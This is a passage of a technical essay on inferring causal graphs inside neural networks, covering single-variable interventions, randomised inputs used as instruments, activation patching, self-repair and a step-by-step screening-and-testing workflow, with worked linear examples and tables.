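Hauser and Bühlmann found that, for single-variable experiments with a known equivalence class, intervening on the variable with the most undirected edges worked as well as their exact calculation. But in simulations with 30 variables and only 50 samples per experiment, choosing at random did just as well, because errors in the estimated graph mattered more than the choice of experiment. They also got better results by fitting one graph to the observational and experimental data together than by fixing the connections from observation and using experiments only to direct them.

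### What the experiments are for in a network

Eberhardt and colleagues note that their bounds don't apply when prior knowledge rules out some graphs. In a network, we know the order of computation, which gives the direction of every edge, so we need experiments only where hidden causes or near-copies make it unclear whether an edge exists.

Hidden causes also make experiments harder. Pepinsky (2014), in *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery*, quotes a later paper in which Eberhardt concludes that experiments on one variable at a time need some parametric assumption in addition to Markov, faithfulness and acyclicity. These assumptions don't include causal sufficiency, which probably explains why the conclusion differs from the $N - 1$ result.

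The problem arises in A → C → B when one hidden variable affects both A and B, another affects both C and B, and we want to know whether A also affects B directly. Randomising A alone isn't enough, because it changes B through C whether or not there is a direct effect. Conditioning on C doesn't help, because C is a collider between A and the second hidden variable. Randomising C alone leaves A and B correlated through the first hidden variable. Without a parametric assumption, we have to randomise A and C together. If we assume all effects are linear, we can instead measure the total effect of A on B, subtract the product of the effects of A on C and C on B, and see whether anything remains.

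*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) allows for hidden common causes and randomly chosen single-variable interventions. In dense random graphs, the expected share of edges pointing the wrong way falls towards zero as the number of variables grows. But the method recovers only the causal order, which is already known for a neural network. It also assumes that changing a variable detectably shifts every variable downstream of it, which isn't true if a backup component compensates for the change.

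Even without hidden causes, single interventions don't separate direct effects from indirect ones. Biologists often perturb each gene in turn, draw an arrow to every gene that responds, and then delete arrows that a longer route could explain. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) shows that the last step wrongly deletes the arrow A → B when A affects B both directly and through C. This mistake would be common in transformers, because information can nearly always skip a component by staying in the residual stream.

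Waldorp and colleagues recommend comparing conditional probabilities across observational and experimental data instead. If X is the only direct cause of Y, then the probability of Y given X should be the same whether we observe X's value or set it. In the invented "say _D" example from the beginning, the chain passes this test. The common cause fails it, because Y has a different probability when we observe X on than when we force it on, so X can't be the only direct cause of Y. Once we also condition on the "Digital" feature, the two probabilities agree.

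### Randomising the input

Controlling the input is a middle course between passively recording activations and altering them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that the input is a network's only outside source of variation. An experimenter who flips a coin to decide whether a text contains "Digital" or "Federal" therefore controls the cause, but the network still produces every internal state by itself.

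Choosing the word by coin flip removes confounding between the word and the activations, because it breaks any dependence between the word and the other inputs. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) points out that the inputs of a feedforward network don't cause one another, so any dependence between them comes from hidden factors in the world that produced the data. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, similarly state that if a feature of brain activity varies with a randomised stimulus, it is an effect of the stimulus.

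The rule doesn't show whether the effect is direct, so Weichwald and colleagues also check whether a feature still helps identify the stimulus once all the other recorded features are known. They applied both checks to EEG recordings of people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The results suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms over sensorimotor or visual areas, but affected activity in some higher areas only through other brain processes.

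The second check is misleading by itself. Suppose $x_1 := S + x_2$, where S is the randomised word and $x_2$ is unrelated to it. A probe trained to recover S will use $x_2$, because subtracting it from $x_1$ leaves S. But S has no effect on $x_2$, so a researcher who took the probe's weights as a list of the word's effects would wrongly include $x_2$.

Randomising too much also defeats the purpose. If we choose every word independently, the network still computes the activations from an input, but the input is gibberish. The alternatives have to be words that could plausibly occur in the same text.

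### Using the input as an instrument

Randomising a word shows what the word affects. To learn whether one activation affects another, we can sometimes use the word as an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. Let X be the randomised word, coded as 1 or −1, and let u be a property of the text that nobody recorded. X and u are independent and both have variance 1. Suppose

$$a := X + u, \quad b := 0.5a + u.$$

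Raising a by 1 raises b by 0.5, but u affects both activations, so regressing b on a gives the wrong answer:

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, b)}{\mathrm{var}(a)} = \frac{0.5 \times 2 + 1}{2} = 1.0.$$

The instrument uses only the part of the variation that comes from the coin:

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X, b)}{\mathrm{cov}(X, a)} = \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.5.$$

Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, give the same formula for a stimulus, a neuron and a behaviour. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) states the two conditions for a valid instrument: X must be independent of the confounder, and it must affect b only through a. The coin guarantees the first condition but not the second.

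| Equation for b | True effect of a on b | Regression | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5a + u$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $0.5a + 0.3X + u$ | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| $0.5X + u$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a has no effect on b, but the instrument gives the same estimate as in the first row. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Networks routinely violate the second condition. Changing one word changes a large number of activations, attention can carry the word's influence to any later position, and the residual stream keeps it available to every later layer. All of the word's influence on b is therefore unlikely to pass through one chosen feature. Jones and Kording warn that unrecorded paths can make such estimates arbitrarily wrong. Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty when they stimulate neurons with light. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023)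 explain in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* that the light usually reaches several neurons at once, any of which could have caused the response.

Repeating the estimate with several words provides a partial check. If the effects are linear, and swapping "Digital" gives an estimate of 0.5 while swapping "Data" gives 0.8, then at least one of the words affects b by another route. Matching estimates are weaker evidence that neither does, because both words might use the same extra route.

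A better instrument is a small random amount added directly to a, since it can affect b only through a. Waldorp and colleagues would call this a soft intervention, because the normal causes of a still act on it. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes something similar for fruit flies, using light to perturb neurons. In its simulations, the estimates approach the true connections, but very slowly, because each neuron could affect so many others. Using the fly's known wiring as a starting guess makes the method far more efficient, and with enough data it still reaches the right answer even if the guess is wrong.

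In a network, a researcher can avoid the fly's statistical problem by running the same text with and without the nudge. In the example above, u then cancels, and b changes by exactly half the nudge. With separate texts, a nudge with a standard deviation of 0.1 would require about 40,000 of them to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.05. Running the same text twice is still a mild intervention on an activation. It measures only the local slope, so it misses redundant causes just as attribution patching does.

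### A workable sequence

These pieces fit together into a procedure:

1. Record activations on varied, ordinary texts, and infer a graph with the order of computation fixed.
2. Pick out the edges that the conclusion depends on and those that the recordings leave in doubt, such as edges from near-copies.
3. Test these edges by randomising words where possible, and otherwise by patching in values recorded on similar texts.
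4. Check that the altered states resemble the recorded ones.
5. Fit the graph again to all the data together.

Mechanistic Validity suggests making the inferred graph more reliable by repeating the inference on many random subsamples and keeping only the edges that recur. This removes edges that arose by chance, but an edge produced by a common cause will recur in every subsample.

The first step, observational screening, should be lenient because patching can later remove a false edge but won't test an edge that the screening missed. CircuitLasso's speed makes it attractive for screening, but it missed more than half of the true edges in networks with known circuits. Yin and colleagues would rather miss an edge than report a false one, which makes more sense for a finished graph than for a list of candidates.

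A random sample of the rejected edges is also worth testing. Suppose screening keeps 5,000 of the 499,500 candidate edges among 1,000 components, and we patch a random 300 of the rest and find no effects. We can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected edges are real. But 1% of 494,500 is nearly as many as the 5,000 we kept, so finding no effects in the sample doesn't show that the graph is complete.

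When the two methods disagree, the disagreement narrows down what went wrong:

| In the recordings | When patched | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Effect | A real influence, though perhaps an indirect one |
| Dependent | No effect | A common cause, or a redundant component that compensates |
| Independent | Effect | A weak or cancelled influence, a dormant backup, or an artefact of an unnatural state |
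| Independent | No effect | Probably no influence on these texts |

Mechanistic Validity interprets the second row as confounding. That is often right, but self-repair can produce the same result. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows how self-repair and erasure can leave a component's total effect uncorrelated with its direct effect. Before deleting the edge, a researcher should patch the component again while holding likely backup components at their original values.

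The recordings from the first step also help the researcher check whether a patched state is natural. They show which values of the other activations normally accompany the value being patched in, so she can choose a source text where those activations are already close to the target's. She can then compare the patched state's distance from its nearest recorded neighbours with the usual distance between recorded states. She should also look for components that are active after the patch but were inactive in all the recordings. If a component never fired on 100,000 independently chosen texts, it probably fires on fewer than 0.003% of texts like them, and an effect that depends on it is weak evidence of how the network normally works. In that case she can try a smaller change or a closer source text. If the effect then disappears, she should report it as a fact about the altered network and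 leave the arrow out of the graph for ordinary text.
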